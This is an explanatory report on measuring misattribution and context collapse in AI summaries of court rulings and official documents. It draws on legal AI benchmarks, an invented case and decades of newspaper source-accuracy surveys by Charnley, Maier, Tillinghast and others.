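# Measuring misattribution and context collapse in AI summaries of legal and official documents

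## The two errors and the documents in which they occur

Misattribution and context collapse are errors in summaries of court rulings, statutes, bills, complaints, committee reports and other official documents. Misattribution is crediting a statement, finding or act to a person, body or document that did not make it. Context collapse is repeating a statement without the conditions, status, date or surrounding passage that determined its meaning. Status is the legal or official force of a statement, such as whether it is an allegation, argument, finding, proposal or final rule. Social media researchers use "context collapse" in an older sense, to mean different audiences merging into one.

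People made both errors long before computers did. Since 1936, journalism researchers have measured similar errors by asking the people quoted in news stories to mark what was wrong. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write summaries too. Lawyers already use these models to prepare litigation papers, and judges are beginning to use them to analyze case law, according to *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of test questions built from Korean court decisions. Someone who reads a summary instead of the ruling (the source document) will rarely notice either error, because the faulty sentence reads smoothly and most of its words may come directly from the ruling.

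### An invented case

Take an invented case, *Harrow v. Transit Authority*. Harrow sues a transit authority over a hazard on a station platform. The trial court dismisses the suit before hearing any evidence, and an appeals court revives it. The majority writes that "on the facts alleged, the Authority may have had notice" of the hazard. The same opinion retells the Authority's argument that the platform was safe. One judge dissents, writing that the ruling "will bankrupt every transit system". A language model then produces this summary:

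> The court ruled that the Authority knew of the hazard and warned that the decision "will bankrupt every transit system".

Both halves of the sentence are based on passages in the ruling, and the quotation is exact. But the majority never decided what the Authority knew, and the warning came from a dissenting judge.

### Invented facts and omissions

An invented fact has no counterpart in the source document. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a catalogue of the errors AI agents make in legal work, distinguishes invention from the inaccurate description of something real. It illustrates invention with a citation to Article 1300 of a civil code that has only 1,260 articles, and inaccurate description with a real article on joint marital property that a model presents as the rule on joint marital debts. A checker can catch the first error by looking up the article number, but has to read the article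 to catch the second. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), courts draw a similar line between plainly fake cases or quotations and the "trickier" misstatements of real ones, though no settled taxonomy exists.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested whether language models could catch speaker errors and condition errors, each planted separately. From 85 decisions of New York's highest court, they built 3,396 short claims, three quarters of them false or unsupported. Seven models were given a full decision with one claim at a time and had to say whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The models were right 86% of the time on average when the claim credited the majority's holding (the part of a ruling that decides the case and binds later courts) to the dissent, or the reverse, and two models scored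 only 77%. The average was 97% when the claim altered a condition, for instance by turning "admissible if" into "admissible regardless of". Demir and Canbaz suggest that a model can check a condition by comparing the claim with a passage of the decision, but must keep track of the passage's place in the whole document to know who is speaking.

The 97% probably overstates how well the models detect context collapse. "Regardless of" directly contradicts "if", whereas a summary that drops the "if" contains no word that conflicts with the ruling. The same models were worse at noticing missing support than contradiction, accepting 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address and 4.3% of those it contradicted. These figures also measure how well models detect planted errors, not how often their own summaries contain them.

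Omission is harder to separate from context collapse, because both leave words out. *TriBench-Ko* defines omission as leaving out facts, precedents or provisions on which the legal standard depends, while adding nothing false. In context collapse, the summary keeps a statement but drops what limited it. The Harrow summary leaves out the Authority's argument that the platform was safe, which is an omission because no sentence in the summary changes its meaning as a result. The summary also leaves out "on the facts alleged", which is context collapse because the sentence that remains means something the court did not write. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) likewise treats lost limits as misrepresentation. It produced faulty test items by instructing a model to broaden a holding by removing its limiting language.

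Omission was the dominant risk among the 13 models in *TriBench-Ko*, so a count that combined it with context collapse could measure mostly omission.

Shortening a document seems to encourage context collapse. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models summarize the management discussion in 300 quarterly reports that large US companies had filed with the securities regulator. The summaries ran to about 4% of the original length. The researchers sorted the facts into headline results, boilerplate and context, which included caveats, comparisons and offsetting signals. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% in the summaries. Two other models then judged whether each text supported a bearish, neutral or bullish view of the company. For summaries produced with a plain instruction to summarize, the verdict differed from the verdict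 on the filing in 31.5% of cases. When the judging models read the same filing again, their verdict changed in 7% of cases. Restoring the lost context brought back the original verdict in 37% of the altered cases, compared with 16 to 19% when the researchers added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. The experiment did not test investors, but it showed that a summary made up of accurate facts could lead models to a different conclusion, partly because context was missing.

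### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source document, whether or not the document is true. A claim is unsupported if the document neither states nor implies it. In a study of news summaries, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez and colleagues (2020) divided unfaithful content into two groups. Intrinsic content misrepresents information in the document, while extrinsic content adds information that a reader could not infer from it. Misattribution and context collapse are usually intrinsic. Extrinsic content may be true, but more than 90% of what the study found was erroneous, in summaries from models that are now long obsolete.

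A claim can therefore be true and still unfaithful to its source. One of the New York decisions that Demir and Canbaz used affirmed a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law without explaining what the section forbids. Models often accepted the claim that the case involved leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The section does cover that offence, but the phrase appears nowhere in the decision, and the benchmark scored the answer as wrong. A lawyer might object that the section number implies the offence. Anyone measuring faithfulness has to decide beforehand how much background knowledge a reader may use.

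The rule is firmer for allegations. A faithful summary of a false allegation must still call it an allegation. Even if Harrow made the whole story up, "Harrow alleges that the platform was hazardous" is a faithful summary of the complaint. If a jury later finds that the Authority did know of the hazard, the faulty summary of the appeals ruling is still unfaithful, because the appeals court had not decided that.

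The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) is a real ruling of this type. The NRA, a gun-rights group, had sued Maria Vullo, formerly New York's financial regulator, for pressing insurers to cut ties with it. An appeals court rejected the claim, and the Supreme Court revived it, holding that the NRA had "plausibly alleged" unlawful coercion. Because the case had not gone beyond a motion to dismiss, the Court assumed that the allegations were true. It said so in one line at the start of its account: "Unless stated otherwise, the allegations aver as follows". Two pages later, it wrote "Vullo and Lloyd's struck a deal", without "allegedly". A summary could copy that sentence exactly and so present an allegation as a finding.

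The case went back to the Second Circuit, which in July 2025 ordered the remaining claims dismissed on the ground of qualified immunity (*NRA v. Vullo*, 2025). This doctrine shields officials from suits unless the law they allegedly broke was clearly established. The judges again accepted the complaint's facts as true to decide the motion. Neither this ruling nor the earlier one in the NRA's favor established whether the alleged coercion took place.

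### Voices and grades of force

Rulings contain many statements that are not the court's own. For *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (2022), law students labelled every argument in the legal reasoning of 373 European Court of Human Rights cases, recording who made it. About 65% of the passages were the court's own. Another 16% restated the applicant's case and 16% the state's, and the few others came from third parties and earlier stages of the proceedings. Attributing a randomly chosen passage to the court would therefore be wrong about one time in three. *HKJudge* (2026) divides the sentences of Hong Kong judgments more finely, into 26 roles covering findings, reasoning and rulings, with separate labels for questions asked at a hearing and for the answers.

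Commercial legal research tools have made both errors. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions. One answer stated that a court had recognized users' intellectual property in a virtual world, when the ruling was only describing what the defendant company had announced. Another stated that a court had found a federal statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. A third recited Missouri legislation against camping on state land, which the cited ruling had struck down. The first two answers are misattributions, and the third is a context collapse. The tests date from spring 2024 and covered answers to questions, so they illustrate the errors but don't show how common they are in summaries today.

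A court decision may also contain the views of several judges. Justia's *Reading a Supreme Court Decision*, a guide for general readers, explains that a concurring justice accepts the outcome but may reach it by different reasoning, and that a dissenting justice rejects the outcome. The main opinion is only a plurality opinion if its reasoning lacks a majority, which the reader must check by counting the justices who joined it.

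Even a court's own professional summarizer can make the kind of mistake at issue here. A US Supreme Court decision opens with a syllabus, a summary that the Court's Reporter of Decisions writes for readers' convenience. According to the Supreme Court's *Table Information* page, the syllabus "constitutes no part of the opinion of the Court". *How Not to Write a Syllabus* (2013) traces that warning to the *Detroit Timber* case of 1906, in which the federal government had relied on the syllabus of an earlier decision and the Court answered that the syllabus had misinterpreted the decision's scope.

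Even within a majority opinion, sentences differ in legal force. A holding binds later courts, at least presumptively, while a side remark (dictum, plural dicta) does not. Abramowicz and Stearns observe in *Defining Dicta* (2005) that judges sometimes state their holdings precisely but more often describe them loosely or leave readers to work them out. They also observe that courts and scholars share no settled way to distinguish holdings from dicta, even in modestly complex cases. Some claims about what a court "held" will therefore have no agreed answer to check them against.

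Documents from legislatures and agencies contain the same mixture. A committee report may print a witness's testimony a few pages from the committee's own conclusions, and an agency may publish a proposed rule in much the same format as a final one. The table lists the main cases, using US practice for courts and rules.

| Passage | Whose statement it is | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Holding in a majority opinion | The court | Decides the case and binds later courts |
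| Side remark in a majority opinion | The court | May persuade, does not bind |
| Argument retold in a ruling | The party that made it | None unless the court adopts it |
| Dissent | The judges who join it | None as law |
| Syllabus | The Reporter of Decisions | None |
| Complaint | The person suing | Allegation |
| Testimony in a committee report | The witness | Evidence for the committee to weigh |
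| Committee recommendation | The committee | Proposal |
| Proposed rule | The agency | Proposal, usually open to public comment |
| Final rule | The agency | Binding once in effect |

### The errors in the Harrow summary

The unit for marking errors is the claim, the smallest statement in a summary that can be right or wrong by itself. The Harrow summary contains two claims.

The summary "The court ruled that the Authority knew of the hazard" identifies the right speaker, since the majority did write about the Authority's notice, but its errors are context collapse. It omits "on the facts alleged", the only sign that the court was assuming facts it had not found. It also omits "may" and changes "had notice" to "knew", although in law a party can have notice of something it merely ought to have known.

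*The court warned that the decision "will bankrupt every transit system".* This sentence quotes a dissent exactly but attributes the words to the court, which makes it a misattribution. A check that only searched the ruling for the quoted words would miss the error. The statement's status also changes, because a dissent's prediction now appears to be the court's. Anyone measuring these errors needs a rule for such overlaps to avoid counting one mistake twice.

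A faithful version might read: "The court revived Harrow's suit, holding that the Authority may have had notice of the hazard if the allegations are true. A dissenting judge warned that the ruling 'will bankrupt every transit system'." This version still omits the Authority's argument that the platform was safe. Adding that argument as "the court found the platform safe" would introduce a new misattribution.

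To measure such errors across many documents, a researcher first draws a sample of source documents and collects or generates a summary of each. The researcher then splits the summaries into claims and decides who or what will determine whether a claim is wrong. In a source-verified survey, the people cited in a summary mark its errors; in a record comparison, the researcher checks the summary against an official record chosen in advance. Next, the researcher writes down the error categories and a separate scale for severity, meaning how far an error would mislead a reader. Raters, who may be people or models, find the passage behind each claim, compare quotations word for word, and check the speaker, conditions and status of every paraphrase. At least two raters independently judge some of the same claims, so the researcher can calculate an agreement coefficient, which measures how often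 they agree beyond chance. The researcher uses the marked claims to calculate error rates with margins of uncertainty, and can compare these with the rates for reporters' accounts of the same documents.

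## How newspaper accuracy surveys work and what they found

Mitchell Charnley, a former newspaperman who taught journalism at the University of Minnesota, published the first source-verified survey of newspaper accuracy in 1936. According to *Accuracy in Journalism*, a review of the field (Porlezza, 2019), he wanted evidence on critics' complaint that "the newspaper is always wrong". He clipped 1,000 news items from three Minneapolis dailies and mailed each one to a person it named, asking what was inaccurate. Respondents found at least one error in 46% of the 591 items returned, and an average of 0.77 errors per item.

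The average of 0.77 errors per item is higher than the share of items with errors, 0.46, because some items contained several. The 591 items had about 455 errors in total (0.77 × 591), spread over about 272 flawed items, or about 1.7 each. People complained most about errors of meaning, followed by wrong names and titles. They also told Charnley that many errors had appeared in earlier articles, so reporters may have been copying them from old clippings.

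### From clipping to count

Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, used a more elaborate version of the method in the largest survey so far, published in 2005. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) describes the procedure. The researchers included only locally produced stories with a byline from the front, metro, business and lifestyle sections, and left out sports, columns, reviews and editorials. They clipped every eligible story until they had enough, usually 400 per paper. Taking every story in turn kept them from picking out the ones that looked suspicious.

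To judge each story, they then chose the first person in it who had witnessed or taken part in the event. They searched for addresses online, and telephoned or emailed when an address was missing or wrong. They mailed nothing until the sample was complete, because reporters who learned of the study might have become more careful.

The four-page questionnaire listed types of error, and sources rated the severity of each applicable type from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). Sources also said what they thought had caused the errors, how much they trusted the newspaper, and whether they had asked for a correction.

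Many people ignore a first mailing. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that Maier's team sent an email invitation, a reminder postcard and three questionnaires to those who had not answered, and that 68% eventually replied. For their European survey, Porlezza and his co-authors had time for only one reminder, two weeks after the first mailing.

Researchers use only the returned stories to calculate the share with at least one marked error and the average number of marked errors per story.

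Surveys that question only one person per story miss some errors. Suppose a newspaper had covered the *Harrow* ruling and attributed the dissenting judge's warning to the court. If Harrow was the first participant in the story, the questionnaire would go to Harrow, who might never have read the dissent and so would not report the misattribution.

### Subjective errors and familiar reporters

In 1967 Fred Berry surveyed sources from three dailies in the San Francisco Bay Area and divided their complaints into objective errors, which are mistakes of fact, and subjective errors, which mislead even when the facts are right. Sources reported at least one error of either kind in 54% of 270 stories. According to *Newspaper Errors* (Tillinghast, 1982), Berry counted misquotes, misspellings and wrong dates or numbers as objective, and omissions, faulty headlines and too much or too little emphasis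 as subjective. Berry also found that when reporters had more time, they made fewer objective errors but more subjective ones.

Context collapse can fall into the subjective class, since the words that remain may all be accurate. *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* (Tillinghast, 1982) reprints two such complaints about San Jose newspapers. In one, a paper reported that a judge had "indicated" that an offender's term would be at least five years. The judge objected that he could not say how long the term would be and had only expressed a hope. In the other, a paper named bottle rockets as the major cause of fires in the area, but the fire captain it cited had meant only fires started by illegal fireworks. Tillinghast classified both errors as omitted qualifying phrases, and the reporters conceded them.

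The old surveys had no separate category for misattribution. Tillinghast lists the 14 types of error that researchers had settled on by then: omissions, underemphasis, overemphasis, misquotes, headlines, spellings, names, ages, other numbers, titles, addresses, other locations, times and dates. A source whose remark was attributed to someone else would probably have marked it as a misquote or a wrong name. The surveys therefore cannot provide a misattribution rate, though they surely recorded some cases under other labels.

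In a survey published in 1970, William Blankenburg applied Berry's two classes to a rural Oregon daily and a suburban California one. Sources found errors in 60% of the 332 stories they returned, most often omissions, misquotes, bad headlines and wrong emphasis. The better a source knew the reporter, the fewer errors the source found. Porlezza attributes this to leniency, but reporters may also make fewer mistakes about people they know, and a questionnaire that only the source fills in can't separate the two explanations. Either way, part of the difference between two papers' error rates may come from how well their reporters know the people they write about.

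### Maier's survey of 14 papers

Maier's team mailed 4,800 stories from 14 regional US newspapers and got 3,287 back. The fieldwork took place in 2002 and 2003, according to *Mistaken Nation* (Farhi, 2012). Sources marked at least one error in 61% of the returned stories, with an average of 1.36 errors per story. They marked factual errors in 48% and subjective errors in 46.5%. Those shares total well over 61%, so about a third of the returned stories must have contained both kinds. The factual error rate ranged from 42% at the best paper to 57% at the worst.

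The table gives the share of returned stories with each type of error and its average severity, alongside the Swiss results from Porlezza and colleagues.

| Error | US stories | US severity | Swiss stories | Swiss severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | | | | |
| Misquoted | 21.0% | 3.0 | 26.5% | 2.5 |
| Headline wrong | 14.7% | 3.1 | 26.6% | 2.4 |
| Numbers wrong | 12.9% | 2.8 | 12.4% | 2.6 |
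| Misspelling | 10.0% | 1.9 | 12.9% | 1.7 |
| Job title wrong | 8.5% | 2.6 | 11.6% | 2.7 |
| Name wrong | 3.4% | 3.1 | 8.0% | 3.6 |
| Location wrong | 2.7% | 2.9 | 3.1% | 3.3 |
| Time wrong | 2.2% | 2.6 | 4.3% | 2.7 |
| Date wrong | 2.2% | 3.1 | 3.1% | 3.0 |
| Address wrong | 1.7% | 3.3 | 2.7% | 3.1 |
| Age wrong | 1.4% | 2.6 | 2.6% | 2.2 |
| **Subjective** | | | | |
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | 3.0 | 34.5% | 2.7 |
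| Quotes distorted | 21.3% | 2.9 | 28.0% | 2.6 |
| Story sensationalized | 18.3% | 3.2 | 21.0% | 2.7 |
| Numbers misleading | 12.7% | 3.1 | 14.3% | 2.7 |
| Story understated | 10.6% | 2.9 | 4.7% | 2.0 |

"Quotes distorted", which included complaints that a quotation had lost its context, is the category closest to context collapse. Adding its figure to the one for "misquoted" could count some stories twice, because a story may appear in both rows. The share of US stories with some complaint about a quotation is therefore between 21.3% (if the two groups of stories overlapped almost completely) and 42.3% (if they did not overlap).

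Sources considered most of the errors fairly mild. US sources gave factual and subjective errors the same average severity, 2.8, well below the scale's midpoint of 4. Severity had little to do with frequency. Wrong addresses appeared in only 1.7% of stories but had the highest average severity, while misspellings were six times as common and had the lowest. An average of 3.0 for misquotes might come from many moderate complaints, or from many trivial ones and a few about errors that did real damage.

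Subjective errors seem to have reduced sources' trust more than factual errors did. The correlation between the severity of errors and a source's trust in the story was −0.62 for subjective errors and −0.46 for factual ones, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation. Sources' opinions of a story may also have affected their severity ratings, since a source who disliked a story probably judged its emphasis more harshly. Ratings of factual errors, such as a wrong address, are less open to this bias.

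Sources most often blamed errors on the reporter's failure to understand the subject, which they cited for 25.9% of the stories with errors. They also cited deadline pressure (18.9%), insufficient research (17.3%), asking too few questions (12.7%), confusing events (12.6%), asking the wrong questions (12.1%), laziness (9.9%) and pressure to beat competitors (6.7%). They cited misinformation from the source for only 0.9%. The sources were guessing, since they had not watched the reporter write the story, and they had an obvious reason not to blame themselves.

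### Switzerland and Italy

Porlezza and colleagues repeated the survey in 2008 with five regional papers in Switzerland and five in Italy, taking 200 stories from each. Swiss sources returned 504 of their 1,000 stories and found factual errors in 60%, compared with 48% in the US. They found subjective errors in 55.5%, compared with 46.5% in the US. Both differences are too large to be explained by chance in who replied or which stories were sampled. Error types ranked almost the same in both countries, with misquotes and inaccurate headlines the most common factual errors.

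But Swiss papers may not have been worse. Swiss sources rated the errors as less severe than US sources did (2.5 against 2.8 on average) and trusted their papers more (5.5 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale). Porlezza and colleagues point out that sources who expect more of a newspaper may report small errors that others would ignore. They also suggest that differences in editing could explain the gap. At least two full-time editors traditionally checked a US story before publication, while European reporters tended to review one another's work. In a later review, Porlezza puts more weight on editing, but the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

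In Italy, only 154 of 1,000 sources (15%) replied. After only 5% of the people cited in a Sicilian paper had answered, the researchers replaced the second southern paper they had planned to include with one from Genoa. Italian sources found factual errors in 51.9% of stories and subjective errors in 55.8%. Porlezza and colleagues had predicted that Italy would have the highest error rate of the three countries, but they call these results exploratory and do not treat the prediction as settled.

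### Why published corrections cannot replace a survey

Maier tested how much a count of printed corrections would miss. Such a count would be far cheaper than mailing thousands of questionnaires. He searched ten papers, eight of which were among the 14 in the main survey, for corrections to the stories in which sources had marked factual errors. Slate reports that about 69% of the 3,600 sources replied and that they identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. It also reports that the papers had corrected 23 of those stories, or 1.9%, and that no paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

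The study relied on sources to identify errors, and some of them were surely mistaken. But even if only half of the 1,220 stories contained errors, and all 23 corrections were to those stories, the papers would have corrected less than 4% of them.

Only about 11% of sources said they had told the paper of an error, and complaining hardly helped. Of the 130 sources who asked for a correction, four (3%) got one. Papers corrected 1.7% of the flawed stories whose sources had not asked. Newswatch reports some signs that papers were more likely to correct front-page stories and stories with many or glaring errors, but 23 corrections were too few to confirm this.

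The number of corrections also depends on how hard a newspaper looks for errors. *The New York Times* printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, by which time it was inviting readers to report errors by email and on a free telephone line. Slate interprets the rise as a sign of diligence, since a paper that hears of more mistakes will correct more. Without an independent estimate of the paper's errors, the number of corrections can't show whether its accuracy got better or worse.

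### Comparing the rates across decades

Maier's 2005 article lists the main US surveys up to then, and Jonathan Stray reproduces the figures in a blog post on measuring news accuracy. Some years in the list are when a survey was conducted, and others are when it was published.

| Survey | Newspapers | Stories returned | Errors per story | Stories with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley, 1936 | Three Minneapolis dailies | 591 | 0.77 | 46% |
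| Brown, 1965 | 42 Oklahoma weeklies | 143 | 0.86 | 41% |
| Berry, 1967 | Three Bay Area dailies | 270 | 1.52 | 54% |
| Blankenburg, 1968 | Two West Coast dailies | 332 | 1.17 | 60% |
| Marshall, 1974 | Two Tucson papers | 267 | 1.12 | 52% |
| Tillinghast, 1980 | Two San Jose dailies | 270 | 0.91 | 47% |
| Maier, 1999 | One Raleigh daily | 286 | 1.13 | 55% |
| Maier, 2005 | 14 US regional papers | 3,287 | 1.36 | 61% |

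People disagree about whether these numbers show a rise in errors. *Getting the Facts Straight in a Digital Era* (Porlezza and Russ-Mohl, 2012) concludes that error rates have been rising. Stray sets subjective errors aside, compares Maier's 48% with the earlier rates, and concludes that little has changed in seven decades. But Charnley's 46% included complaints about meaning, so it is not a purely factual rate. The table can't resolve this disagreement because the surveys did not count the same things.

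Surveys differed on whether misquotes and headline errors were objective or subjective. Berry counted misquotes as objective and headlines as subjective, while Blankenburg thought neither fitted easily into either class. Tillinghast treated both as subjective. Maier counted both as factual but listed "quotes distorted" as a subjective error. In Tillinghast's San Jose survey, 63% of the errors were subjective. Counting misquotes as objective lowers that to 53%, and counting headlines as objective too lowers it to 47%. The same questionnaires can also give different rates. Philip Meyer, who worked with Maier's data, sorted the errors differently and got somewhat different results. For the Raleigh survey, WNYC Studios reported an error rate of 59%, while Maier's own later list has 55%.

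Later lists also mix measures. Porlezza's review gives 60% for the Swiss survey next to Maier's 61%, but the Swiss figure covers only factual errors, while Maier's covers both kinds. The review also gives 54% for a 2009 study of Irish newspapers. That figure comes from the researchers' own fact-check, in which 29 of 54 items contained an error, not from the questionnaires that 134 news sources returned in the same project.

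Longer stories give reporters more chances to make mistakes. In San Jose, sources found errors in 40% of stories shorter than 10 column inches and 63% of those longer than 20. A paper could therefore lower its share of stories with errors by printing shorter ones, even if its reporters were no more careful with each fact.

Non-response adds another uncertainty, because the returned questionnaires don't show whether people with a grievance were more likely to reply or too annoyed to bother. The error rate for all 4,800 stories in Maier's survey would have been 42% if everyone who didn't reply had found nothing wrong, and 73% if they had all found an error. The same calculation gives a range of 27% to 68% for Charnley's 1,000 items. For factual errors in the Italian papers, the range is 8% to 93%, so the 15% response rate can support few conclusions. The true rates are unlikely to be at either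 extreme, but many of the differences between decades are smaller than these ranges.

All of the surveys in the table covered local or regional papers, and mostly their local news. Smaller studies have applied the method to other kinds of news. NewsLab's *They identified someone else with my name on the screen* describes a survey of people interviewed for television news, 85 of whom replied. Tillinghast cites studies of specialized stories, such as science reporting, in which sources found between 2.16 and 6.2 errors per story, far more than in general news. In his own San Jose survey, however, sources found errors in a larger share of general interest stories (63%) than of government stories (58%) or police and court stories (40%). Court and government stories are the closest these surveys come to legal and official documents, but the figures come from 270 stories in two papers that shared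 a newsroom. The sources were also judging news coverage, which may draw on interviews and events as well as on a ruling or a report.

The figures are also old. Porlezza's 2019 list of the main surveys ends with the Swiss and Italian survey, whose questionnaires went out in 2008, and no source-verified survey of newspapers since 2015 has become well known. Some newer accuracy research doesn't survey sources. MediaWell's *Just How Accurate Are American News Media*, for instance, describes a comparison of news coverage with federal spending on defense, welfare and health. The most recent large set of US error rates from the people quoted in the news is the one Maier's team collected in 2002 and 2003.

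## Deciding who settles whether a summary is wrong

The newspaper surveys let the people quoted in a story decide whether it contained an error. For a summary of a ruling or an official report, a researcher can rely on the document's author, the text itself, or an independent expert, usually a lawyer. The choice can change the error rate considerably, so the researcher should make it before anyone marks a summary. The table shows how far each of the three can settle some typical disputes.

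| Question in dispute | Text | Author | Independent lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the quoted words appear in the document? | Settles it | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
| Who is speaking in the passage? | Usually settles it | Can clear up careless drafting | Decides if the text is unclear |
| Did the summary drop a condition? | Settles it | Adds little | Decides whether the loss changes the legal meaning |
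| What does an ambiguous sentence mean? | Leaves it open | Can explain the intention | Decides what a reader may fairly take from it |
| Is the statement a holding or a side remark? | Often leaves it open | Cannot bind later courts by explaining | Gives a reasoned view that other lawyers may reject |
| Does the emphasis mislead? | Leaves it open | Has a view, and often an interest | Decides |

Nobody has to decide whether the document is true, since the study measures faithfulness.

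It is often unclear who the author of a legal document is. A judge who drafts a majority opinion can explain what he or she meant, but the other judges who joined the opinion may have understood it differently. A statute has no single author. Most people named in a legal document did not write it, and they may dispute what it says. If a researcher sent a summary of Harrow's complaint to the transit authority, its lawyer might mark the faithful sentence "Harrow alleges that the platform was hazardous" as an error because he or she believes the platform was safe.

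### When reporters could answer the complaints

Unlike most of the newspaper surveys, Tillinghast's asked reporters whether they accepted the errors that sources had marked. In the summer of 1980 he spent four weeks in the shared newsroom of the two San Jose dailies and mailed almost every bylined local story, 496 in all, to the main person it cited. Sources returned 270 and marked errors in 47% of them. He then gave each complaint to the reporter who had written the story, and 47 reporters filled in questionnaires.

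Leaving out headlines, which reporters did not normally write, sources had specified 200 errors. Reporters disputed 78% of them. Their answers depended heavily on the type of error:

| Type of claimed error | Claims | Reporters agreed | Reporters disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (facts, numbers, spellings) | 84 | 46% | 54% |
| Subjective (omission, misquotation, emphasis) | 116 | 5% | 95% |

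Reporters conceded about 39 objective errors and 6 subjective ones. Even if each of those 45 errors had been in a different story, only 17% of the 270 stories would have contained an error that both sides accepted. The error rate is therefore 47% or at most 17%, depending on who decides. Tillinghast gives a slightly higher figure for the reporters, two in every ten stories, but he got it by treating the roughly 20% of claims they accepted as a share of stories.

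Reporters had an obvious motive for denying mistakes, and some groups denied them far more often than others. Reporters aged 36 or older accepted 40% of the complaints against them, while younger ones accepted 14%. Those who had worked for only one or two newspapers accepted 47%, and those who had worked for three or more accepted 16%. Tillinghast argues that if sources had simply been mistaken, all groups of reporters would have disputed the complaints at about the same rate. The argument isn't conclusive, since older reporters may have covered different subjects and received better-founded complaints. Still, these differences make it hard to treat a reporter's denial as proof that the story was right.

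The reporters distrusted the sources' judgment. In 44 cases where a reporter rejected a complaint and explained why, about 60% of the explanations were that the source was too involved in the events to see them clearly. Just under 40% mentioned a pet project the source wanted to promote. Tillinghast concluded that much of what sources called error was a difference of opinion. That is probably right for many complaints about emphasis, but the 95% figure doesn't establish which side was correct about an omitted condition. It shows that the two sides could almost never settle such a dispute between themselves, and complaints about context collapse would mostly be disputes of this kind.

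Police and court stories drew fewer complaints than general news. Tillinghast speculates that sources and reporters see a narrow, well-defined subject similarly, which leaves less room for misunderstanding, but he did not test this. If he is right, people may disagree less about summaries of a ruling than about accounts of a neighborhood quarrel.

### When sources were likely to be right

In his other paper on the San Jose survey, Tillinghast looked at complaints where the source had supplied a correction and the reporter had replied. He found that reporters tended to accept a complaint when the source had provided the information, when the information was about the source, or when the mistake made the source look incompetent in their own field.

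He prints 18 complaints about factual details, including misspelled names, a wrong job title and a loss of $2.5 million reported as $250,000. Reporters conceded 10 of the 11 complaints in which the detail was about the source or came from the source. They conceded two of the other seven, in which the source was correcting information about someone else that came from somewhere else. The numbers are small, and a reporter's concession doesn't prove an error, but few people would dispute how someone spells their own name.

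Expertise mattered when the complaint was about a missing qualification. Tillinghast gives five examples, from a fire captain, a tree specialist, a judge, a physician and a police officer, and reporters conceded three of them. The judge had said he hoped an offender would serve at least five years, but the newspaper reported that he had indicated the offender would. He was a good authority on this point because he was correcting a report of his own words on a matter within his profession.

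Reporters rejected all five complaints about paraphrasing. A college newspaper adviser objected to a story that described his staff as undecided about "liquor and tobacco ads", when he had spoken of beer and wine. The reporter replied that they were all "in the same alcoholic bag". That paraphrase may be good enough for a general reader, but it would be inaccurate in a summary of a licensing law that treats beer and spirits differently. A lawyer would be better placed than the adviser or the reporter to identify that error.

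In another case, a source complained that a story gave $30 as the average a gold-hunter could find in a day, when he had given it as the minimum. The reporter's notes showed that the man had used the word "average" several times. Tillinghast remarks that sources later judge a story by what they meant, even when the reporter accurately wrote down what they said. The author of an official document could likewise mark something in a summary as an error when the document does contain it.

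A second judge had granted an injunction that forced a city to rescind its ban on some fireworks. The judge told Tillinghast that the story's facts and quotations were correct, but that its "tenor" was that the judge had been insensitive to the fire hazard. The story had not made clear that the judge ruled only on the issues the parties presented. Letters, telephone calls and face-to-face confrontations followed.

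Tillinghast treats this as a complaint about the judge's public image, but the story may also have misrepresented the ruling. If the written ruling was limited to the issues presented and the story omitted that limit, readers could have mistaken a narrow legal decision for a judgment that the fireworks were safe, which would be context collapse. If the limit existed only in the judge's mind, the story was faithful to the ruling, and the judge was asking for a better explanation than the ruling contained. The judge's account doesn't show which of these happened, but anyone with a copy of the ruling could check.

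Sources also found errors more often in stories that relied on several sources (52%) than in stories that relied on one (42%). Some of the people in Tillinghast's examples counted as errors things that someone else had told the reporter. A losing party asked to check a summary of a ruling would be tempted to do the same, because most rulings also recount the other side's case.

### Checking a summary against the record

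In record comparison, the researcher chooses an official record in advance and checks the text against it, claim by claim, rather than leaving the people in the story to decide whether it is wrong. In journalism research, the method is associated with Kocher and Shaw (1979) and Kocher (1981).

The method has a weakness when applied to news. A reporter who attended a council meeting may know more than the clerk who wrote the minutes, so a mismatch between the story and the minutes does not show which is wrong. The record may also cover only part of the story, so the researcher cannot judge the rest.

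Neither difficulty arises with a summary of a document, because the record used to check the summary is the document itself. If a ruling gives the wrong date for an accident, a faithful summary repeats that date as the court's account, and a summary that silently corrects it departs from its source. If the researcher finds no basis in the document for a claim, they count it as unsupported, whereas in news the check could not settle such a claim.

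The researcher still has to choose the right record. A bill may change several times before it passes, and a court may correct an opinion after releasing it, so the study should store the exact version that the model or reporter summarized. The researcher also decides which accompanying documents count. The New York traffic case described earlier depended on whether a reader could look up the statute that the decision cited. Making these choices in advance stops a rater from searching for another document to support or refute a claim.

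Comparing the Harrow summary with the record is enough to settle the misattribution. The warning about bankruptcy appears in the dissent, so the summary would still be wrong even if the majority judges told a researcher that they privately agreed with the warning. The comparison can also show how the summary changed the majority's wording about notice, but a lawyer would need to judge whether "knew" differs from "had notice" in law.

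Errors of emphasis and omission are harder to catch. A rater who checks each claim in a summary against the document will not find passages the summary left out. Every claim in the fireworks story could have passed such a check, since even the judge accepted its facts.

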